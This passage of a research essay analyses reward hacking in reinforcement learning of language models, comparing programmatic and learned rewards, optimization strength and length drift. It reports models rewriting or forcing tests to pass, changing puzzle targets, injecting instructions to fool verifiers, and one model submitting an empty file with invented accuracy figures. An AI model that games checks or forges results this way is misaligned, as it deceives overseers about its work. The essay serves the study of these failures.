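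This is the most extreme form of hard gaming of a programmatic signal, but a program computed the reward in both conditions, and the difference was that one group could edit it. Wu and Tang present this setup as a stress test and do not claim that it is typical of production systems. Their result supports the premise that a grader is dangerous when the policy can alter it, but gives no reason to think that a program the policy cannot alter is more dangerous than a model grader.

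Learned judges have a related weakness even when every file is read-only, because they have to read the policy's text, which can contain instructions or claims about the verdict. In Huang and colleagues' tests, one verifier accepted 35.2% of wrong answers that contained an injected instruction, while three others accepted fewer than 1%. The impersonation that Kenton and colleagues observed exploited the same weakness. A program that extracts a number and compares it with another doesn't have this weakness, because the surrounding text doesn't affect the comparison.

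Adding a judge can also make a programmatic reward harder to exploit. When Wu and Tang added a penalty based on a language model's judgment of whether a response was cheating, the rate of test rewriting fell from 99.9% to 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 23.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, which still left a good deal of hacking.

### What the word "programmatic" predicts

On this evidence, being a program does not in itself make a reward exploitable. The clearest effects come from which errors the signal accepts and whether the policy can write to the grader. Grading and noise seem to influence how training goes wrong, though the evidence for grading is thin.

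The number of tasks on which an accepted error works may matter most. *Wrong the Same Way* reports that hacking rose when a verifier accepted the same error across many prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, because training on one prompt could no longer change the responses to others. This could explain why Zhang's leaky tests did so little harm. The wrong programs they accepted were specific to their problems, and all 55 in the largest group Zhang examined were different. By contrast, listing the trains works on every one of Helff and colleagues' puzzles, and replacing the tests with a print statement works on every programming problem. This comparison agrees with the finding about shared errors but does not test it, because the experiments also differ in model and task.

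Programmatic rewards do often have these dangerous properties. A coding agent needs tools, and those tools may give it access to the tests. The same grading code often serves thousands of tasks, so a model can exploit a single bug on all of them. Knowing that a reward is programmatic may therefore help predict hard gaming in practice, even though a well-isolated program that checks a short answer is among the safest signals in these experiments.

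Programmatic rewards are also easier to fix once someone finds the exploit. Helff and colleagues could state exactly what was wrong with listing the trains, and renaming the trains removed the reward for listing them. When developers find that a policy is fooling a judge, they can use a stronger judge or add a critic, but in the experiments so far these changes have reduced the exploitation without ending it.

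## Whether reasoning-era training applies more optimization

If programs are not inherently easier to cheat than reward models, something else must explain why so many reports of hard gaming come from the reasoning era. Stronger optimization can explain it only if reasoning training optimizes harder than RLHF did, and if harder optimization produces tricks where lighter optimization produces drift. The first condition is difficult to check, even though it sounds obvious, because measures of optimization strength don't always agree.

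### Five measures of optimization strength

- KL moved: the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, which developers can limit but do not set directly.
- Steps: how many times the algorithm updates the policy.
- Samples per prompt: how many responses the policy writes to each prompt before an update. If one response in a thousand contains a trick, a group of 16 includes it 1.6% of the time and a group of 64 includes it 6.2% of the time.
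- Learning rate: how much each update changes the parameters.
- Exploration: how varied the policy's attempts are. A policy that gives nearly the same answer 64 times explores less than one that gives 16 different answers.

A run can apply strong optimization by one measure and weak optimization by another. Thousands of steps at a tiny learning rate may barely change the policy, while a few large updates can change it a lot before it has sampled anything unusual.

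Newer models tend to be both more capable and more heavily trained, but a model's capability is a poor predictor of how often it cheats. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tools and multi-step tasks, such as filtering logs or speeding up code. The study recorded how often each model completed a task and how often it took a shortcut, such as reading the grader's files or forging an intermediate result. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about equally often, at 87.9% and 88.5%, but o3 took shortcuts in 11.8% of its runs and Opus 4.5 took none.

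### How much change a KL budget allows

The simplest form of optimization is best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. No training takes place, so we can calculate exactly how far the selection moves the distribution. Rank every response the policy could give by its score, and let u be the share of responses that score lower than a particular one. Best-of-n multiplies that response's original probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

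KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The limit is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 4.55 nats for n = 256. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat the limit as exact, which is correct as long as no two samples tie. If the policy can produce the same response twice, the true figure is lower, and it is zero for a policy that always gives the same response, however many samples we draw.

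The factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ is never larger than n, so best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely. A trick that appears in one response in a million can appear in at most one in 3,900 under best-of-256. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy produced by the last one. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt can therefore move the policy much further than the 1.84 nats of best-of-16.

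The same mathematics gives the smallest KL at which a policy can make a particular change. Using a trick in every response requires at least log(1/p) nats, where p is the trick's original probability. For drift in response length, if lengths follow a bell curve, raising the average by s standard deviations requires at least s²/2 nats.

| Change to the policy | Smallest possible KL, in nats |
|---|---|
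| Average length rises by one standard deviation | 0.5 |
| Average length rises by two standard deviations | 2.0 |
| A trick goes from 20% of responses to all of them | 1.6 |
| A trick goes from 1% of responses to all of them | 4.6 |
| A trick goes from 0.1% of responses to all of them | 6.9 |
| A trick goes from one response in a million to all of them | 13.8 |

Some changes to a policy take much more optimization than others, which is a good argument for the optimization explanation. Light training can make a policy drift somewhat but can't make it switch entirely to a rare trick. However, the argument depends on how rare the trick is. If the policy already uses a trick a fifth of the time, making it dominant takes less optimization than a large change in length, so light training could be enough. The models that Wu and Tang trained often rewrote their tests within the first 10 steps, which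 suggests that this trick needed little optimization.

### The over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how the true quality of a policy's responses changes as optimization moves the policy away from its starting point. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

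The gold score first rose and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

gold score under best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

gold score under reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly over-optimization reduces it. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The values of α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. The team chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

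If the proxy's errors were only ordinary, independent random noise, selecting for a higher proxy score would always raise the gold score too, though by less than expected. The gold score eventually fell, so either the noise was unusual or the policies were finding responses that the proxy systematically overrated. Gao and colleagues' curves show how far quality fell, but not what the responses looked like. The average could change smoothly even if the policies switched suddenly to a trick on individual prompts, at different points in the optimization.

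A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's. This is another reason to treat capability and optimization strength separately. The team also found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping: it limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their other settings.

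Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different optimization methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and also far more before over-optimization began. Some of that KL may be unrelated to reward, since a policy can change its wording in ways that don't affect the reward model's score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

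That alternative doesn't help much in comparing RLHF with reasoning training. A reward model's points and a verifier's pass rate have no common unit, so nobody can hold the score equal across the two. Classic RLHF also used proximal policy optimization (PPO), while many reasoning runs used GRPO. Even if every developer published how far its models had moved in KL divergence, the figures wouldn't reliably show which models had been optimized more strongly.

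The 2022 curves left open how the limit on useful optimization depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL budget, σ the spread in true quality among responses and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

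The gain first grows with the square root of K, as Gao and colleagues had found. Once K passes roughly the logarithm of pM, further optimization cannot improve the guarantee, because the comparisons contain no more information about which responses are best. A tenfold increase in data raises this limit by only 2.3 nats. To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They tested it on best-of-n and on direct reweighting of the starting policy's responses, so its accuracy for long reinforcement learning runs is still unknown.

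The revision gives developers a principled reason to train only lightly on reward models. It gives no similar reason to limit training on unit tests or answer checkers, whose errors do not come from having too few comparisons. A developer who followed it would still train lightly on learned signals and heavily on programmatic ones.

### What the training settings show

The table lists the settings for several runs, including some of the experiments on judges and verifiers. A dash means the value is missing from the comparison, not that it is zero.

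| Run | Source of reward | KL coefficient | Steps | Responses per prompt | KL reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, PPO runs (2022) | Reward model | 0 in most runs | — | — | — |
| Wang, judge runs (2026) | Language-model judge | 0 | 150–250 | — | — |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero (2025) | Programs | 0.001 | 10,400 | 16 | — |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, second stage of R1 (2025) | Programs, with reward models for the last 400 steps | — | 1,700 | — | — |
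| *SimHack* (2026) | Program with a loophole | 0.001, or 0.01 in some runs | about 230 on average | 16, or 8 to 64 in some runs | — |
| *Countdown-Code* (2026) | Program with a loophole | — | about 470–625 | — | — |

The experiments in the last two rows appear below. The step count for *Countdown-Code* is an estimate based on its 3,000 to 4,000 training problems, five passes through the data, and a batch size of 32.

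R1-Zero had by far the most steps. It trained on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours, while all of R1's training, including reinforcement learning, took about 80 hours on the same hardware. GPU time depends on the size of the model and the length of its responses as well as the number of updates, so it is a better measure of expense than of optimization strength.

The KL coefficients don't show the expected contrast. Gao and colleagues turned the penalty off in most of their 2022 experiments, so training without it predates the reasoning era. But they were studying over-optimization, and a company preparing a chatbot for release would have had good reason to keep the penalty. The table's most serious gap is that it includes no commercial RLHF run of that kind.

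The last column is empty. Even a reported KL for R1-Zero would be hard to interpret, because its reference policy moved during training. The divergence from that reference could stay small while the model moved far from its original distribution.

Counting responses can also overstate how much optimization a verifier applies. Some of R1-Zero's responses would have had no effect on the policy, because every response in their group passed or every one failed. This rarely happens with a reward model, because its graded scores are rarely identical across a whole group.

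The evidence only partly establishes the optimization explanation's first claim, that reasoning-era training applies more optimization. R1-Zero's step count is very high, and Lambert's textbook supports the view that GRPO runs generally use more samples per prompt than RLHF did. But it is still unknown whether reasoning runs move policies further from their starting points or apply more pressure per response.

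### Whether more optimization turns drift into tricks

The clearest sign that small budgets favour soft features comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven strengths of KL constraint.

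Rafailov and colleagues checked how well the length of a response predicted the change in its probability in DPO-trained models. Length explained more of the change under small KL budgets than under large ones, and more in small models than in large ones. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features. This fits the optimization explanation's account of light training. However, they measured the share of the change that length explains, so a heavily trained model could still have written longer summaries than a lightly trained one.

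With larger budgets, quality as judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse, so the models must have been over-optimizing something besides length. Rafailov and colleagues do not identify a trick that replaced length. DPO would also be unlikely to find one, because it trains on a fixed set of responses and never rewards the policy's new attempts.

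Evidence about the other extreme comes mostly from experience, as with Lambert's overtrained RLHF models that repeated random tokens. The run in which Huang and colleagues' policy collapsed into gibberish is better documented. The fine-tuned verifier stayed the same throughout, so continued training must have contributed to the collapse. But a similar run with the off-the-shelf verifier did not collapse, so the amount of training mattered only when the verifier had a weakness that the policy could exploit.

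Both cases show that a long run on a learned signal can end in hard gaming, but neither shows the full sequence that the optimization explanation predicts. In that sequence, a policy first drifts towards longer or more flattering answers, then switches to hard gaming under the same reward.

### Changing the recipe while keeping the reward

A better test of optimization holds the reward fixed and varies the training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did this in *SimHack*, with 325 runs, 33 training recipes and more than 19 million responses. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed either the real tests or a weaker check with a loophole.

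With the first loophole, the prompt mentioned a `run_tests()` function but didn't show it. The model could write its own, which the weaker check would run. With the second, the prompt included a few example tests and the weaker check ran only those, so a model could pass by hardcoding their answers. Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were hacks.

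The recipe had a large effect on the onset. Raising the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 could make it earlier, which makes sense if a larger sample is more likely to contain the first few hacks. The learning rate seems to have mattered too. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the default of 7 × 10⁻⁵, the 4-billion-parameter model probably never reached the onset. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset for any run that doesn't reach it, and at this learning rate their predictions matched every real result exactly, which would be very unlikely if the onsets had varied.

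The order of the problems also affected when hacking began, even with the number of steps, the learning rate and the number of responses unchanged. Starting with the easiest problems led to hacking earlier than many other orders did. Four specially designed orders delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard ones. Two runs can therefore match on all the usual measures of optimization strength and still give a policy very different opportunities to learn a hack.

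Chance also affected when hacking began. Deng and colleagues repeated each of eight recipes ten times with the larger model. When they used five of the runs to predict the typical onset in the other five, the average error was 23.5%. In experiments that compare one run with another, as Helff and colleagues did in their puzzle study, a difference of a few dozen steps in when hacking begins may therefore be due to chance.

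To predict the onset without running the training, the team built a simulator. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, hack or do something else. The simulator draws a batch of responses from these probabilities and then updates the probabilities for every problem:

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

Here α strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do on a problem, and β adds the effect of responses to other problems. Both depend on which responses the batch contained. The team estimated α and β from ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then simulated eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model. The simulated onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average, about half the error from using five real runs. The simulator also ranked the recipes by risk quite accurately (rank correlation 0.85).

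These results are good evidence that training settings influence when hard gaming takes over. They do not show that the settings determine whether gaming is soft or hard, because both loopholes offered a discrete trick and Deng and colleagues counted only hacks of those kinds. The hack label for the first loophole also covers some correct programs whose accompanying tests were too weak to catch an incorrect program.

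The second loophole is a more direct test of how training changes the kind of behaviour. At the start, many of the responses that passed only the example tests were ordinary wrong programs, and clearly hardcoded answers were much rarer. Both earned full reward, yet hardcoded answers eventually dominated. The theoretical optimum would have kept the original proportions, so the actual course of training must have favoured hardcoding. One likely reason is that hardcoding the examples works on any problem, while a particular mistake earns reward only where it happens to pass. The result may partly reflect the prompt, which asked for "the most minimalist" code that passed the examples and so comes close to requesting hardcoding.

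These results took an average of about 59,000 responses per run, roughly 1% of R1-Zero's total. Hard gaming therefore does not require heavy reasoning-era training when a loophole is easy to exploit and the model already has some tendency to use it.

### When equal training gives different results

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) varied the starting model while keeping the reward and the training recipe the same. The task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines a list of numbers to reach a target. The model received the puzzle in one file and the test in another, and it could rewrite both. It earned the reward if the test passed. A separate check, not used in training, recorded whether it had solved the original puzzle.

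Of eight instruction-tuned models trained directly with GRPO, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the files, while the other six got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models that had not learned to cheat on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) in which o4-mini had cheated without being asked.

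After fine-tuning on data that included cheats, several models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates above 96% in the final evaluation. When the team removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and ran the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Because the reinforcement learning was the same in both cases, optimization strength cannot explain the difference. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even after fine-tuning on the data that included cheats.

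The starting data also affected which trick the model learned. The prepared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always changed the test so that it returned true. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Both tricks are hard gaming, and both worked under the same programmatic reward.

Khalifa and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the cheating rate of lightly seeded models from close to zero to nearly 100%. Both the seeding and the reinforcement learning were necessary for that increase. For a given amount of optimization, however, a small difference in the starting policy determined whether hard gaming appeared at all.

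EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes the opposite problem, since the group wanted its models to hack and mostly couldn't get them to. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier, some with trivial flaws and others with flaws that would challenge the best open models. The problem descriptions contained hints that a model could use to work out the exploit. The group then trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trying different learning settings, different mixtures of exploits and a second attempt with feedback.

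The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the rewards from the flawed verifier and those from a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. The flawed verifier also accepted some buggy programs that weren't attempts to hack, so the gap overstates the hacking.

EleutherAI suspected that Qwen3 models do not readily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. To check, the group fine-tuned several models on 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the rest. When asked to find exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS-20B used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%.

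Qwen3 models hacked readily in *SimHack*, so the family is not simply resistant to hacking. In *SimHack*, one loophole worked on every problem in a run, whereas EleutherAI's models faced many different exploits. This fits the earlier finding that hacking grows when the same error works across many prompts, although the two projects also differ in model size and training settings. EleutherAI had the resources for only fairly short runs, and much longer training might have produced more hacking. Within that limit, the project is evidence that more optimization does not reliably lead to hard gaming, even when every problem has an available exploit.

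### Models that received the most training

The earlier comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which comes from Thaman's benchmark, is the most direct evidence from large models that heavy reinforcement learning is associated with hard gaming. DeepSeek-V3's rate was 0.6% (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero's was 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap appeared in all four families of tasks, where R1-Zero's rate ranged from 12.1% to 15.8%.

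The models also took different kinds of shortcut. V3 typically read answers that the grader had left accessible. R1-Zero more often skipped required steps, forged their results or tampered with the evaluation. In one clear example of hard gaming, R1-Zero had to train and test a predictive model. It read the code that checked submissions and found that the checker never opened the file containing the trained model. It then submitted an empty model file along with invented accuracy figures.

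Thaman calls the comparison observational. The models differ in more than the reward signal and the strength of optimization, since DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples of good responses and gave R1-Zero none. R1-Zero may therefore have lacked training that would have discouraged shortcuts. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, with rates rising from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 6.8% for o1 and 11.8% for o3, but these models also differ in other ways, including capability.

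Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are harder to reconcile with the optimization explanation. Both were recent models when Thaman tested them, and neither took a single shortcut on the standard tasks. The objection has become stronger with the results of the security company Gray Swan (2026), which began publishing independent safety measurements in December. The company reports that the models with the lowest hack rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, with rates between 0.7% and 9.5%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, gives individual figures:

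| Model | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The lowest rate comes from only 25 test scenarios, so small differences near the top of the table mean little, but the gap between 4% and 50% is too large to dismiss for that reason. If OpenAI and Anthropic train their leading models at least as much as their competitors do, optimization strength cannot by itself explain which released models hack most. But outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning each model received, so the ranking by amount of training is a guess.

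A defender of the optimization explanation can reply that developers also differ in how well they prevent hacking, and there is good evidence that prevention can hide the effects of training. Reinforcement learning drove Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate above 96%, but the rate was below 20% when Khalifa and colleagues deducted part of the reward for detected cheating. Thaman reduced the average shortcut rate across all 13 models from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing the models, by protecting the grader's files and checking each step more strictly.

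Prevention may also be less complete than a low score suggests. On harder versions of Thaman's tasks, which took more work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts, Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from zero to 1.8% and Opus 4.5's from zero to 1.2%. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but no model's rate fell. Deng and colleagues also cite a 2026 Anthropic report that hacks and loopholes in training had begun to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. If so, a low rate in the finished model would partly reflect efforts to suppress hacks that training had encouraged.

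This reply weakens the objection, but it makes released models nearly useless as a test, because a defender could attribute any low rate to good prevention and any high rate to strong optimization. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% might come from heavy training, weak safeguards or a reward that happened to accept the kind of trick Gray Swan tests for, and readers can't tell which from the published rate.

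## Length growth, hedging and other soft effects under verifiable rewards

Policies trained against verifiers can drift, which would not happen if programmatic signals led only to hard gaming. In one case already discussed, a program rewarded only sufficiency, and the policy padded its explanations with irrelevant features. The best-known drift in reasoning models is in length. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero against programs, the model's responses grew steadily longer throughout training. If this growth is soft gaming, it is strong evidence against the signal explanation. But longer answers alone do not show gaming, because they may also be better.

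### Three possible causes of longer responses

Responses can grow for at least three reasons:

- Useful reasoning: the policy works through more steps or checks its results, and so solves more problems.
- An artefact of the loss, which is the formula that turns advantages into parameter updates. The loss can favour long responses even when the reward does not.
- Padding: extra text raises the reward without improving the answer.

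Growth in response length is gaming only if the extra text is padding. If the extra text is useful, forcing the policy to write less should lower its accuracy. If the growth is an artefact of the loss, changing the loss should stop it while the reward stays the same. Padding needs a reward that depends on length in some way, and a program that checks only the final answer gives the same score with or without filler.

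Many researchers read the growth in R1-Zero's response length as a sign of useful reasoning, especially self-reflection. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested this reading on DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from before reinforcement learning. On 500 mathematics problems, the base model already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "Wait". R1-Zero wrote them more often, but the extra self-reflection did not necessarily make its answers more accurate. This weakens the case that the growth was useful because of self-reflection, but the growth may still have been useful in other ways, since a longer calculation may contain no such phrases.

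### How the loss can lengthen wrong answers

GRPO gives each response one advantage and applies it to every token (a word or part of a word). In its original form, it also divides each token's contribution by the number of tokens in the response. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer and 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer.

At the point where the shorter answer stopped, the update penalizes stopping by 0.01 but penalizes continuing, as the longer answer did, by only 0.001. Although both answers failed, the policy learns to avoid stopping much more strongly than to avoid continuing. The bias reverses for correct answers, because a short correct answer gets more reinforcement per token than a long one. As a result, the policy's wrong answers tend to get longer and its correct answers shorter.

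Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a correction, Dr. GRPO, which divides the loss by a constant instead of by the response's length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems with each version of the loss. Under both, responses at first grew longer as reward rose. When reward began to level off, responses kept growing under the original loss but did not grow in the same way under Dr. GRPO. The correction also made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter, and reasoning performance did not decline.

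The early growth remained after the correction, so it may reflect useful reasoning. The later growth looks mostly like a side effect of the loss. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of dividing by length. But both runs used the same reward, so rewarding longer answers cannot explain the difference between them.

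The artefact supports neither explanation of gaming. The same loss would produce the same bias with a reward model, and although more training gives the bias more time to act, following it does not increase the policy's reward. The bias may also have affected classic RLHF. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined divided the loss by response length, although the PPO formula does not. Some of the length growth that researchers attribute to reward models could therefore have come from the PPO code.

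The artefact should lengthen responses more when the policy fails more often. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that, in models that work with images, harder training problems produce more wrong answers, and so more pressure towards length, until the policy can solve most of them. A measurement in *R²PO* (2026) fits this pattern. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems had grown from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at 212. But the comparison covers only 100 problems, and the set of problems a model gets wrong changes as it improves.

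Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that giving every token in a response equal credit, rather than self-reflection, is the main reason responses get longer. This claim is too broad if it means that equal credit alone makes responses longer, because the effect also depends on how the loss weights long and short responses.

### A loss under which length follows correctness

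Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *CLIFF*, that a policy cannot gain reward through length alone. In their analysis, GRPO lengthens responses only when the correct ones are longer, on average, than the incorrect ones.

The two results assume different losses. Han and colleagues use the loss from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. *λ-GRPO* (2025) explains that the original GRPO loss splits one reward among the tokens of a response, whereas DAPO gives equal weight to every token across all responses in a group. Under DAPO, a long wrong answer therefore gets a larger total penalty than a short one, and length no longer reduces the penalty per token.

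To measure the pressure on length, Han and colleagues treat each token except the last as a decision to continue and the last as a decision to stop. They add up the advantages of the decisions to continue and subtract those of the decisions to stop. Since the advantages in a group sum to zero, the result simplifies to

length pressure = N × σ × (average length of correct responses − average length of incorrect responses)

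where N is the number of responses and σ the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, so that σ is 0.433. If the correct ones average 400 tokens and the others 600, the pressure is 8 × 0.433 × (−200), or −693, and responses should get shorter. If the lengths are the other way round, the pressure is +693.

The same count can give different results for the two losses. Suppose a group has two correct answers of 550 tokens each and six wrong answers, three of 100 tokens and three of 1,000. The correct and wrong answers have the same average length, so the pressure is zero under the DAPO loss. Under the original loss, the short wrong answers get most of the penalty per token, so the count is positive. The original loss therefore pushes towards longer responses even though length and correctness are unrelated in this group.

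Length growth under the DAPO loss is therefore more likely to be useful than growth under the original loss, but the formula does not prove that it is. Correct answers might be longer for an incidental reason, such as restating the question, and the update would reinforce that too. The count is also rough, because it treats every token as a place where the response might have ended. It assumes that responses finish, but those that reach the length limit nearly always fail, which adds some pressure toward shorter responses.

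### When responses collapse instead

The division by length can also shorten responses. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 vision-language model twice, changing only the loss. Its responses grew longer with GRPO but became steadily shorter with GSPO, a variant that treats each response as a unit.

Both losses divide by length. Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the difference in response length to clipping, a safeguard that discards updates that would change the policy too much at once. GSPO clips whole responses, and with the settings they used, it discards more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones. The training problems also affected length, since responses grew under GSPO too when the team added harder mathematics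 problems.

Liu, Yin and colleagues then multiplied each response's loss by its length, which cancels the bias. They compared the corrected loss with GSPO on two text models:

| Model | Average length, GSPO | Average length, corrected loss | Average accuracy, GSPO | Average accuracy, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens | 68.0% | 80.0% |

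Here the correction made responses longer, and accuracy rose. Dr. GRPO removed a similar bias and made wrong answers shorter. Both results are consistent with an artefact that lengthens or shortens responses depending on whether correct or wrong responses dominate the update.

The collapse is a harmful side effect, since the reward did not favor shortening ordinary responses. The team's reward penalized length only in responses close to the maximum length, and the penalty was the same under both losses. The extra length under the corrected loss is probably useful reasoning, though that loss could also have improved accuracy in other ways.

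### Growth under a reward model and under a verifier

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, measured response length under both learned and programmatic reward signals. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 chat models on scores from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B on mathematics problems with known answers.

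| Reward | Model and benchmark | Average length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,171 → 2,343 | 77.2 → 90.6 |
| Reward model | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 778 → 1,670 | 50.2 → 53.5 |
| Reward model | Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,139 → 2,374 | 66.6 → 85.8 |
| Reward model | Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 737 → 1,993 | 40.1 → 33.9 |
| Verifier | R1-Distill-7B, MATH500 | 3,994 → 5,006 | 92.1 → 92.1 |
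| Verifier | R1-Distill-7B, AMC23 | 6,385 → 7,256 | 89.8 → 90.3 |
| Verifier | R1-Distill-7B, AIME24 | 13,213 → 11,079 | 52.4 → 57.1 |
| Verifier | R1-Distill-7B, AIME25 | 14,032 → 12,540 | 39.4 → 44.7 |

Under the reward model, length at least doubled on every chat benchmark. The larger model's scores rose too, so some of the growth might have been useful. To find out, Li, Lou and colleagues repeated the training with a modified reward, multiplying each response's reward by

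1 / (1 + α × response length / average length in the group)

With α at 0.33, a response of average length keeps about 75% of its reward, and one twice that length keeps about 60%. Qwen3-8B then scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the improvement didn't require the doubling in length. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model trained without the modification wrote almost three times as much and scored lower than before. This is soft gaming of a learned signal, as the signal explanation predicts.

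With the verifier as the reward, responses grew by 25% on MATH500 with no gain in accuracy, but they shrank on the two harder AIME benchmarks while accuracy rose. With the modified reward, the model scored 94.0 on MATH500 using 1,764 tokens, so most of the text the verifier-trained model wrote on that benchmark was unnecessary. But the verifier did not reward that text, so the growth on MATH500 is best classed as a side effect.

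It is unclear whether the loss caused the length growth. The objective that Li, Lou and colleagues print doesn't divide by response length, but code often differs from the published formula, as the PPO implementations showed. The policy may instead have written more on easy problems because the extra steps slightly raised its chance of being right, which is how Li, Lou and colleagues explain length growth under verifiers. On balance, the comparison favours the reward-signal explanation, though the two settings differed in starting models and tasks as well as rewards.

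The link between a learned signal and drift is stronger where researchers directly changed the signal's preference for length. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes training on a continuous score from a learned critic that favoured short responses, even among equally correct responses to the same problem. The researchers tested four levels of correction for this preference, starting with none. Without correction, responses became 35.2% shorter during training. With progressively stronger correction, length changed by −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. The policy drifted in the direction of the remaining preference, so a learned reward does not always lead to longer responses.

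### Length effects that a program can cause

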